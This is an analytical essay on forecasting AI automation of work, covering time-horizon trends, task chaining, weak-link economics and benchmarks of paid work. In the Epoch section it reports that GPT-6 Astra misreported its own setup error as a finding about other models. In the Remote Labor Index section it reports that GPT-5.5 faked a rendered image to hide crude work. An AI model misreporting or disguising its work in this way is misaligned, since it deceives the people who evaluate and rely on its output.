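Human ratings may also flatten the curve, because raters disagree about quality for reasons unrelated to task length. If raters gave the wrong verdict at random 15% of the time, the difference in success between short and long tasks would shrink by 30%. They would have to be wrong 37.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, to shrink the difference to a quarter of its original size.

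METR's automatic checks have the opposite weakness. They detect errors that a reader might miss, but they don't detect everything a colleague would object to. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed the automatic tests. This implies that the success rate on real work is lower than the tests indicate, but it doesn't show whether the slope would be shallower with human judges.

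The form of the answer probably matters more. The MIT researchers explain the slope by describing a task as a chain of steps in which one fatal error ruins the result. On this account, the slope is steep if longer tasks have many more steps that depend on one another. METR's agents have to carry out every step, so a longer task gives them more chances to fail. The models in the MIT study wrote at most 700 words whether the task would take a person half an hour or 25 hours. They also got all the information in advance, and finding it may account for many of those 25 hours.

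The MIT researchers suggest that the word limit would, if anything, make the slope steeper, since it would hurt answers to long tasks most. That is true if raters penalise incomplete answers. But a rater who reads a short plan for a long project can't see the errors that would appear while carrying it out.

Data from inside OpenAI suggest a steep slope for work that agents carry out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its researchers use agents, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) criticizes forecasts based on METR's data and compares OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success with an extrapolated 26.7 hours. The extrapolation is 133 times too long, which puts the internal horizon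 at about 12 minutes.

Success fell from 80% on 12-minute tasks to 46% on tasks of about three hours, which implies a slope of roughly −1.3. This estimate is rough because it rests on two points, and the researchers chose which tasks to delegate. Still, these were real workplace tasks, and the slope is much closer to METR's than to the MIT one. Absolute performance is closer to the MIT result, since agents were far more reliable on METR's tidy tasks than on OpenAI's own work.

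Both studies also leave out many tasks. METR needs tasks that software can check. The MIT researchers started with 18,786 tasks and dropped the 37% that GPT-4 rated as offering little scope for saving time, including tasks that are mostly physical. They also required that a language model be able to complete every scenario in text. This screening removes many of the tasks that are hardest for AI, which makes the remaining ones more alike. The MIT results are good evidence of gradual gains in written answers to self-contained questions, but AI could still abruptly take over physical work or long projects with many dependent steps.

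### Tasks of the same length can differ greatly

Even a perfect measure of duration would capture only part of a task's difficulty. The MIT figures for two groups of occupations with similar average task lengths show how much else matters:

| Occupations | Average time per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 10.1 hours | 49.8% |
| Construction and extraction | 12.1 hours | 68.4% |

With a slope of −0.27, the success rate would fall from 68.4% to 49.8% only if tasks became nearly 800 times longer. In this comparison, the type of work or the raters' standard evidently matters far more than task length.

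METR finds large differences too. Horizons have also grown exponentially in the other fields it has examined, but from different starting levels, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Even within its own task set, success varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

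A smooth curve can therefore hide abrupt changes. If AI goes from never succeeding at a task to always succeeding, but does so in different years for different tasks of the same length, the average success rate still rises gradually. A worker whose job depends on one of those tasks would experience a sudden change even as the average rises gradually. The MIT data show that broad groups of occupations don't change abruptly, but they provide little evidence about individual tasks.

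Difficulty also doesn't rise uniformly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, October 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that every tenfold increase in length adds the same difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose with length between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere, so going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes takes much less progress than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the disagreement with the MIT study harder to explain, because most of the MIT tasks take longer than half an hour, a range in which length clearly affects difficulty in METR's data.

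METR has since added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also discusses how the best models are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at judgment than at coding. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Task length doesn't capture this difference between coding and judgment. Software can check code and mathematical proofs, but not the quality of a research idea.

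### Whether progress in 2026 has overtaken the projections

The MIT researchers call their projections an upper bound. They expect the cost of more computing power to slow progress, and they see signs that improvements in algorithms may be slowing too. But the newest models in their study date from August 2025, and most evidence since then suggests faster progress.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. Those models first appeared in September 2024, about halfway through the MIT study, so the study's results should already include some of their effect. But the MIT researchers found that a steady trend fits the workers' ratings well. Either reasoning models helped less with office tasks than with benchmarks, or the quarterly estimates are too imprecise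 to show an acceleration.

METR estimates that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. This is the main result of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

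AI progress as a whole may also have sped up only once. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale training for reasoning later. If so, the leading company's pace hasn't doubled twice, and another doubling may not follow.

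At the MIT rate of 0.36 in log-odds a year, success on 90-minute tasks would rise from 70% in the third quarter of 2025 to 90% in the first half of 2029. At twice that rate, it would reach 90% in mid-2027. The faster projection assumes that when benchmark progress doubles in speed, workers' acceptance of AI's answers also rises twice as fast, which nobody has tested with models from 2026.

OpenAI's data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, suggest a much larger acceleration. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity of 13 models the company has trained since GPT-3.5, measured on text from OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts each next piece of text, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham,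 2026) fits two straight lines to these results, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Some of the acceleration may come from how it was measured. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text and that its models don't all split text into pieces the same way. He still thinks the acceleration is probably real. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent pace is partly catch-up and may not last.

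Even if the fall in loss is real and lasting, it doesn't mean that AI's ability to do people's work is growing seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz also finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although models improved enormously in the almost three years between their releases.

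According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's loss breaks with its earlier trend, but two broad measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, don't. If progress on office tasks had sped up as much as the fall in loss, the success rate on 90-minute tasks would have risen from about 74% in February 2026 to about 96% by December. METR tentatively explains the gap between loss and capability by suggesting that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more before they answer. A model that predicts text better may therefore not gain as much from long reasoning, which many of the harder tasks require.

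## Jobs made of several tasks and the effect of missing skills

A success rate of 96% on individual office tasks would still be too low for AI to take over many whole jobs. If a job consists of ten such tasks and AI succeeds or fails at each independently, it gets all ten right only 66% of the time. Many jobs also include tasks that AI can't do at all. The share of jobs AI can do is therefore smaller than the share of tasks it can do, and the difference depends on how the hard tasks are spread across jobs.

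### From tasks to whole jobs

Suppose AI can do half of all tasks and every job has three tasks. If tasks are assigned to jobs at random, AI can do all three in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of jobs. If each job has either only tasks AI can do or only tasks it can't, AI can do 50% of jobs. For the cases in between, let task difficulties follow a bell curve centred on AI's current capability, with the difficulties of tasks in the same job correlated.

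| Correlation between tasks in a job | Three-task jobs AI can do fully | Ten-task jobs AI can do fully |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 31% | 17% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

The 9% figure is 1 in 11, rounded. At a correlation of 0.5, each task's difficulty is the sum of a part shared by the whole job and a part specific to that task, and the two parts vary equally. AI can do all ten tasks only if the shared part is easy enough to outweigh the hardest of the ten task-specific parts. This requires one draw from a bell curve to exceed ten other draws from the same curve, which happens one time in eleven.

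The correlations in the table are between tasks within jobs, while Epoch AI's median of 0.73 is a correlation between benchmarks across models, so it can't be used to judge which row is realistic. Even if a single general factor explained all the differences in capability between models, AI could fully do only 0.1% of ten-task jobs if every job mixed easy and hard tasks at random.

Timing changes too. In the earlier example, difficulty had a spread of 30 points and AI gained 10 points a year. AI can do a whole job only once it can do the job's hardest task, which gives these figures for ten-task jobs:

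| Correlation between tasks in a job | Delay between half of tasks and half of jobs | Time from 20% to 80% of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.5 | 3.2 years | 4.1 years |
| 1 | none | 5.0 years |

AI takes longer to become able to do jobs with a random mix of tasks, but it then becomes able to do most of them within a shorter period. This is because nearly every such job contains at least one very hard task, and the hardest tasks in different jobs are about equally hard.

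### When the quality of tasks multiplies

A job that AI can do only in part still changes. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, analyse jobs in which one badly done task spoils the rest. The name comes from the faulty rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which the economist Michael Kremer used in 1993 as a model for production in general. In such a job, the qualities of the tasks multiply:

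output = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Ten steps with a quality of 0.95 give an output of only 0.60. To reach 0.95 overall, each step would need 0.995.

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through what happens when machines take over some of the tasks. A worker has *h* hours, and the quality of a task is *a* times the hours spent on it. With *n* tasks, each gets *h*/*n* hours. If machines of quality *θ* take over *k* tasks, the worker divides the same hours among the remaining *n* − *k*:

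output before = (*ah*/*n*)ⁿ

output after = *θ*ᵏ × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a job has three tasks and output is the product of their qualities. The worker does each task with a quality of 1, so output is 1. A machine then takes over one task and does it with quality *θ*. The worker now has 50% more time for each of the other two, whose quality rises to 1.5, so output becomes 1.5 × 1.5 × *θ*, or 2.25*θ*. Output therefore rises if *θ* is above about 0.44, which is less than half the worker's quality on that task.

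The example assumes that 50% more time makes the work 50% better. This may be roughly true of a lawyer's strategy for a difficult case, but extra time can't do much to improve a correctly completed form. Refocusing therefore probably helps less in most jobs than the formula implies.

Multiplication also leads firms to adopt several machines at once. Suppose the original output is worth $100 a day and each machine costs $200 a day. At a machine quality of 1.25, the firm would have $81 a day left after machine costs with one machine and $69 with two, so it buys none. At a quality of 1.30, it would have $93 left with one machine and $107 with two, so it buys two. A small improvement takes the firm from no machines to two because each machine multiplies the value of the other.

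Partial automation can raise pay, because better performance on the automated tasks makes the worker's remaining tasks more valuable. As with the better drill, employment grows if a 1% fall in price raises sales by more than 1%.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, the usual indices of AI exposure, which add up the tasks AI could affect, overstate how many workers AI will displace. Imas adds that the same indices can understate the danger to jobs with few tasks. A firm that spent $10 million to automate one task would keep paying the worker's wage if 19 other tasks still needed a person, but would save the whole wage if no other task did. Imas's main example is long-haul trucking, where the job is mostly driving. About 3 million Americans drive trucks. A management consultant, by contrast, has seven or eight tasks that depend on one another.

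A reader commenting on Imas's essay argues that a firm may have little reason to automate any one task in a large job until AI can do nearly all of them, and then has reason to automate the whole job at once. Workers in such jobs, including the consultant, could become more valuable for years and then lose their jobs suddenly.

### Where the gaps fall in a workflow

The order of the tasks also matters, because someone has to check AI's work whenever it passes back to a person. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand or give it to AI and check the result. AI can also do several adjacent steps in a row, which they call a chain, with a person checking only the last one. If any step fails, AI starts the chain again, so the expected time is

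time to prompt and check the last step / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … )

where each *q* is AI's chance of success on a step. In one of their examples, the steps look like this:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI's success rate | Expected time with AI, step checked separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

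If each step is assigned separately, a person should do steps 1 and 2 and AI should do step 3, for a total time of 35.4. If AI does all three in a chain, the total is 4 / (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6. AI then does step 2 even though a person is nearly twice as fast at it, because doing it by hand would interrupt the chain and require a separate check of step 1.

This result depends on the final check catching every earlier mistake. In an analyst's report, for example, a reader may notice a strange chart but miss that AI fetched data for the wrong year. If checking a long chain of steps properly takes much more time than checking its last step, people will keep doing more of the steps themselves.

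In another of their examples, a job has two easy steps, which each take 8 units of time by hand, and two hard steps, which each take 6. AI succeeds at an easy step 70% of the time and at a hard one 30% of the time. If easy and hard steps alternate, using AI never saves time, so people do the whole job by hand in 28 units. If the two easy steps are adjacent, AI does both with one check, and the total falls to 24.2. Changing only the order of the steps therefore raises the share that AI does from none to half.

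When tasks form a chain, steady progress in AI can also reduce working time unevenly. In a two-step example from Demirer and colleagues, AI's quality rises towards 1. Below 0.5, the firm doesn't use AI. From 0.5 to about 0.92, AI does only the easy step, and working time falls from 14 units to 10.3. Above that, AI does both steps, and working time falls from 10.3 to 4 as quality approaches 1.

To test the model, the researchers combined data on which tasks people give to Claude with lists of the tasks in 872 occupations. The lists are unordered, so a language model arranged the tasks in the most likely order. Runs of adjacent tasks done with AI averaged 1.45 tasks, short but longer than when the tasks were randomly shuffled. Among similar tasks in different occupations, AI use was about 5 percentage points more likely when a neighbouring task also used AI. This suggests that AI's abilities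 cluster within jobs, though it doesn't show that AI did the neighbouring tasks in one go.

They found no clear effect of scattered AI-suited tasks in these occupations. But in 525 business processes whose order practitioners had recorded, AI use was lower where AI-suited steps were more scattered, even when the share of such steps was the same. The process data gives better evidence on the order of steps but weaker evidence on AI use, because they had to match each step to the most similar task in the occupational data. None of these comparisons shows cause and effect.

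### Weak links in the whole economy

Economists apply the same idea to entire economies using the elasticity of substitution, *ε*, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If *ε* is above 1, an economy can grow without limit by doing more of the tasks machines are good at. If it is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones limit output however cheap the others become.

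Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the scarce tasks weak links and use an elasticity of 0.3. They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of national income:

output after / output before = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(*ε*/(1 − *ε*))

Software is about 2% of US national income. With an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only 2%. Half of all the work people do accounts for about a third of national income, and the gain from automating it depends heavily on the elasticity:

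| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited |

(Jones and Tonetti round the first figure to 18%.)

In the formula, displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were equally productive there, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%. But those tasks would then have twice as many workers, and without additional capital, wages would fall by 63%. As in Korinek and Suh's model, wages can collapse while people still have essential work.

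Jones and Tonetti cite studies of capital and labour, which mostly find elasticities of substitution between 0.3 and 0.7, as evidence that the elasticity between tasks is low. It should be lower than those estimates, because they also include the effect of firms changing which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti also note that the share of income paid for computers fell from 4.3% to 3.0% after 2000, even though computing power grew enormously, as we would expect if plentiful computing can't replace the tasks around it.

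However, a low elasticity limits what machines can achieve only while the set of automated tasks stays fixed. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their later productivity growth. The estimate is rough, since they asked ChatGPT how many tasks firms had automated in each period.

Their forecasts depend just as much on how fast that spread happens. If AI follows the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth becomes explosive around 2060, but only once machines can do the last human tasks. If 5% of tasks always require people, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold and then grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining work.

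*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) likewise argues that growth won't accelerate until machines can do the vast majority of weak-link tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from Jones's essay. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), however, describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

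### Physical work and data as bottlenecks

Physical work is the most obvious candidate for a lasting weak link. The economist Pascual Restrepo argues that with enough computing power, AI will eventually do all the work that growth depends on, and workers' share of income will approach zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes one assumption by making physical tasks far more expensive to automate than cognitive ones.

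In Bara's example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as replacing an hour of cognitive work. AI can do all cognitive work after 11.5 years but all physical work only after 92. Between those two points, workers receive half of all income. They keep a share of income permanently only if computing power stops growing or if machines can't do some essential physical task however much computation they use.

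The 80-year gap comes mostly from the assumption that computing power grows by 22% a year. If it grew tenfold every year, the gap would be seven years. The workers' share also depends on an assumption, because Bara sets the elasticity of substitution between physical and cognitive work at exactly 1, which fixes the share of income each receives. As cognitive work became abundant, the workers' share would rise towards 100% if the elasticity were below 1 and shrink towards zero if it were above 1.

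Other tasks may be bottlenecks because AI has too little data to learn them. In Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), doing a task produces data that makes machines better at it, so machines take over data-rich tasks first. They eventually take over the rest if *ε* × *η* is at most 1, where *ε* is the elasticity and *η* measures how strongly more data raises a machine's productivity. If the product is above 1, machines may never do some tasks.

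For example, suppose machines do two tasks and have twice as much data on the first. In a simple version of the model, where productivity rises with data to the power *η*, they produce 2^(*εη*) times as much of the first task as of the second. If *εη* is 0.5, the first task yields 1.4 times as much output, and therefore new data, as the second. Since this is less than double, the second task gradually catches up. If *εη* is 1.5, the first task yields 2.8 times as much new data, and the gap widens.

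Weak links therefore have opposite effects in the short and long run. At any given time, a low elasticity makes the tasks only people can do more valuable. But it also keeps people doing a lot of those tasks, which produces the data machines need to learn them. Long-run wages stagnate if machines eventually do everything, but keep rising if automation remains partial.

Full automation still takes a long time without new capital. The share of tasks left to people falls as a power law, so each halving can take longer than the last. For example, the share might fall to a half after 10 years, a quarter after 20 and an eighth after 40. Full automation can happen without the condition on the elasticity when data for one task also helps with related tasks. Machines then eventually do every task, provided that each task connects to every other through a sequence of related tasks.

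The model probably overstates how easily data accumulates. Every software change leaves a precise record, but a day of kindergarten teaching leaves almost none unless someone films it, and the film would still miss much of what the teacher noticed. Firms have begun to record office work to train AI, so data may stop being a bottleneck for office work long before it does for care or repair work.

### Fewer places for displaced workers to go

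In these models, workers can move freely to whatever tasks remain. In practice, people move most easily to occupations that use similar skills, and AI is likely to affect those occupations at the same time. A data analyst could most easily become a financial analyst or a market researcher, but both jobs are about as exposed to AI as data analysis.

Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, scored 306 US occupations on cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill, then used wages and employment between 1980 and 2010 to estimate how readily workers change occupations when relative pay changes. Without skills in the model, a 1% rise in an occupation's relative wage increases its relative employment by about 3.1%. With skills included, the increase is 4.8% between cognitive occupations but only 1.1% between occupations that need different kinds of skill.

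A 10% fall in demand for an occupation lowers its wage by 2 to 5%, depending on how many similar occupations are also affected. Changing occupation let workers recover only 20% of the wages they lost to automation, compared with 30% in a standard model. Cognitive skills transfer more easily than manual ones. This should help office workers, but only if some cognitive occupations remain less exposed to automation.

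The speed of change also matters. Since 1985, movement between occupations has absorbed about two-thirds of the changes in demand that automation caused. In a scenario where AI has an effect of the same size by 2030, it absorbs less than a third at first, and wages fall sharply. Fan used ChatGPT to rate which tasks AI could do, so the scenario depends on the accuracy of those ratings. The finding that workers rarely move between very different kinds of work, however, is based on actual wages and employment.

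### Redesigning jobs around the gaps

All the calculations about whole jobs assume that firms keep each job's list of tasks fixed. Suppose ten lawyers each have the same ten tasks of equal length, and AI takes over nine of them but lacks the skill for the tenth. AI can't do any of the ten jobs in full, but one lawyer could now do the remaining task for all ten. The firm still needs all ten lawyers only if customers want ten times as much legal work or if the remaining task expands to fill the lawyers' time.

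The tasks AI can't do are easiest to combine into one job when they are the same across jobs, such as meeting clients. Few people could do all the remaining work if it were negotiating in one job, inspecting a building in another and repairing a pump in a third. AI weaknesses shared across many occupations may therefore protect fewer jobs than the same number of unrelated weaknesses would.

Redesigning a job also has costs. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a firm pays workers for all the skills their jobs require, even while they do simple tasks, but dividing a job means someone has to hand the work over. Suppose a specialist who earns $100 an hour spends six minutes on a form, which costs the firm $10. An assistant who earns $20 an hour could do it in the same time for $2, but if the specialist needs six minutes to explain it, the total is $12. If AI wrote the instructions and reduced the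 explanation to one minute, the total would be less than $4, and the firm would divide the job.

AI can also lead firms to make jobs broader. If it does the difficult part of a task and leaves only simple checking, one person can cover more tasks without needing a higher wage. Demirer and colleagues therefore don't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. They tested only how firms use AI within existing jobs, because firms haven't had enough time to reorganise.

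In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a radiologist who interprets images and advises other doctors. If AI reads the images, a hospital could combine advising doctors with supervising the AI, or give the two tasks to different specialists. The effect on pay depends on which work remains. If software takes over routine bookkeeping, an accounting clerk's remaining work is harder and fewer people qualify for it, so pay can rise while employment falls. The opposite can happen when software takes over the hardest part of a job, because more people can do the rest. Studies that assume each occupation keeps the same tasks can miss these effects.

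## How well general scores predict paid work and employment

Before a firm reorganises jobs around AI, it has to know which tasks a model does well enough to take over. A general score is the easiest evidence to get, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one such score. In 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models that score well on the index could also do the work of Epoch's own staff.

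### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. People graded the results against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index, but on these tasks Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable.

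Fable's score of 82% may be further from automation than it looks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, from October, in which the score was the share of rubric items a model's work satisfied. The rubric lists what an employee's work would have to get right, so a model can take over a task only at 100%. If a rubric had 20 items and a model met each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 20 only 2% of the time. It would need to meet each item 97% of the time to have an even chance of meeting them all. In practice, failures probably cluster on the harder items, so the chance of a perfect score is higher than 2%, but the missing points are also the hardest to gain.

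The October round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needs judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to work from.

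The November models had similar trouble with research. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, so a firm couldn't rely on them to judge whether their work was good enough. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch AI maintains the test. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI removes tasks once AI can do them, the share of tasks in the test that AI can do will stay near zero, no matter how many tasks AI takes over.

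The 17-point gap is also imprecise. Suppose the difference between two models' scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 11 tasks, the average difference has a standard error of 7.5 points, so a measured gap of 17 points is compatible with a true gap from zero to 34. Fable is probably better at this kind of work, but it is unclear by how much.

The ranking of models may differ for other employers. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

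The gap also doesn't prove that the index is useless for predicting work. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index in October, and both scored 65% on the staff tasks. All the models in the study were also among the best available, and a general score predicts little when models are so close in ability. The index would probably do much better at predicting whether Fable 5.2 or the original GPT-4 is more useful at work.

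### Two tests of paid work that disagree

Two larger tests cover many more kinds of work, and they give very different impressions of the same models. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks based on real work in the US economy, and each takes a professional seven hours on average. OpenAI chose the fields by their contribution to GDP, and hundreds of experts helped build the tasks. Experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's.

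The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of freelance projects that professionals had already completed. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or an average of $600 each. One client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different stone. Another supplies a voiceover and wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The automation rate is the share of projects in which human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

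| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Level with experts | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Probably above experts | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 15.8% |

The GDPval results date from February 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported the newest Remote Labor Index results in July. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 differ by two percentage points, or five projects, which could easily be luck, but Fable 5's lead is too large to be luck.

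Both tests compare AI with a professional, so a stricter pass mark probably doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 matched experts on one and failed 97.5% of the projects on the other. Project length doesn't seem to be the main problem either. If AI failed mostly because freelance projects have more parts that can go wrong, we would expect success on the Remote Labor Index to be lower for projects that take professionals longer. It is slightly higher, if anything, though the trend is uncertain because there are so few successes.

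The type of work matters more. Many of the freelance projects involve 3D design, video, audio or architecture, and AI has to operate professional software with a screen and mouse, which is a known weakness. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites a finding that METR's time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline ones. AI still can't do some short projects, such as transcribing music or testing a game in real time, while current models finish some longer coding and digital art projects in minutes. GDPval's tasks are tidier and leave out much of this kind of work.

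The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. Its researchers adjusted the judge until its overall success rate for four earlier systems matched the human evaluators' rate of about 3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 18.8% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the accompanying file would see that the actual 3D model was crude.

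The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Its scores were therefore a good guide to which models were better, but not to how much paid work they could do.

The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose by 2.0 log-odds in less than eight months, or at least 3 a year. That is nearly twice the pace implied by METR's figures and about eight times the pace in the MIT survey of office tasks. But some of the rise comes from a better setup. The newer models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticise drafts until they improved. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

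### Whether GDPval can give early warning

In February 2026, before the latest freelance results, Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that GDPval had failed as a leading indicator of automation. Models had caught up with experts on the benchmark soon after its release, yet AI's economic effects remained limited. He blamed benchmark design. Researchers want tests they can run quickly and grade automatically, so they choose clean tasks with clear answers and leave out the messy parts of a job.

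The muted effects are weak evidence by themselves, because a leading indicator should change before the effects it predicts, and firms had had only a few months to react. The complaint about automatic grading also applies less to GDPval than to most benchmarks, since OpenAI says its automated grader can't fully replace human experts. The Remote Labor Index supports Ho's conclusion better, because it shows the same models failing at paid work in the same period, and that result doesn't depend on how quickly firms adopt them.

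Ho proposed that people try to automate tasks from their own jobs, and tested three from his. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of its results were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after about 40 comments it still had so many small faults that Ho would rather have started again. The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes Ho about two tedious hours. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

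| Task | Ho's 50% date for AI doing it acceptably |
|---|---|
| Rebuild the website | Late 2027 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy the article to both sites | Mid-2028 |

Ho found the article easier to do than the website but expected AI to take longer to become capable of it. One reason is that companies can train models more easily on tasks with clear right answers. These are one person's forecasts about three tasks. He did not expect to lose his job once AI could do all three. If AI could prepare good podcast questions, for instance, his colleagues would still have to follow the answers and improvise during the interview. He thinks people's work can keep shifting to the remaining tasks in this way for longer than most people expect.

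### Average quality and an employer's own tasks

Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains how two models with the same score can be worth different amounts to an employer. A benchmark gives each type of task a certain weight, but each organisation has its own mix. If *b* stands for the benchmark's weights, *w* for the organisation's and *ℓ* for the model's error rate on each type of task, then

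organisation's error rate − benchmark's error rate = (*w*₁ − *b*₁)*ℓ*₁ + (*w*₂ − *b*₂)*ℓ*₂ + …

The difference is positive when the organisation does more of the tasks that AI handles badly. Suppose a benchmark gives equal weight to coding, data analysis and design, while a firm's work is 60% design, 20% coding and 20% data analysis.

| | Coding | Data analysis | Design | Benchmark error rate | Firm's error rate |
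|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 10% | 45% | 20% | 30% |
| Model B | 45% | 10% | 5% | 20% | 14% |

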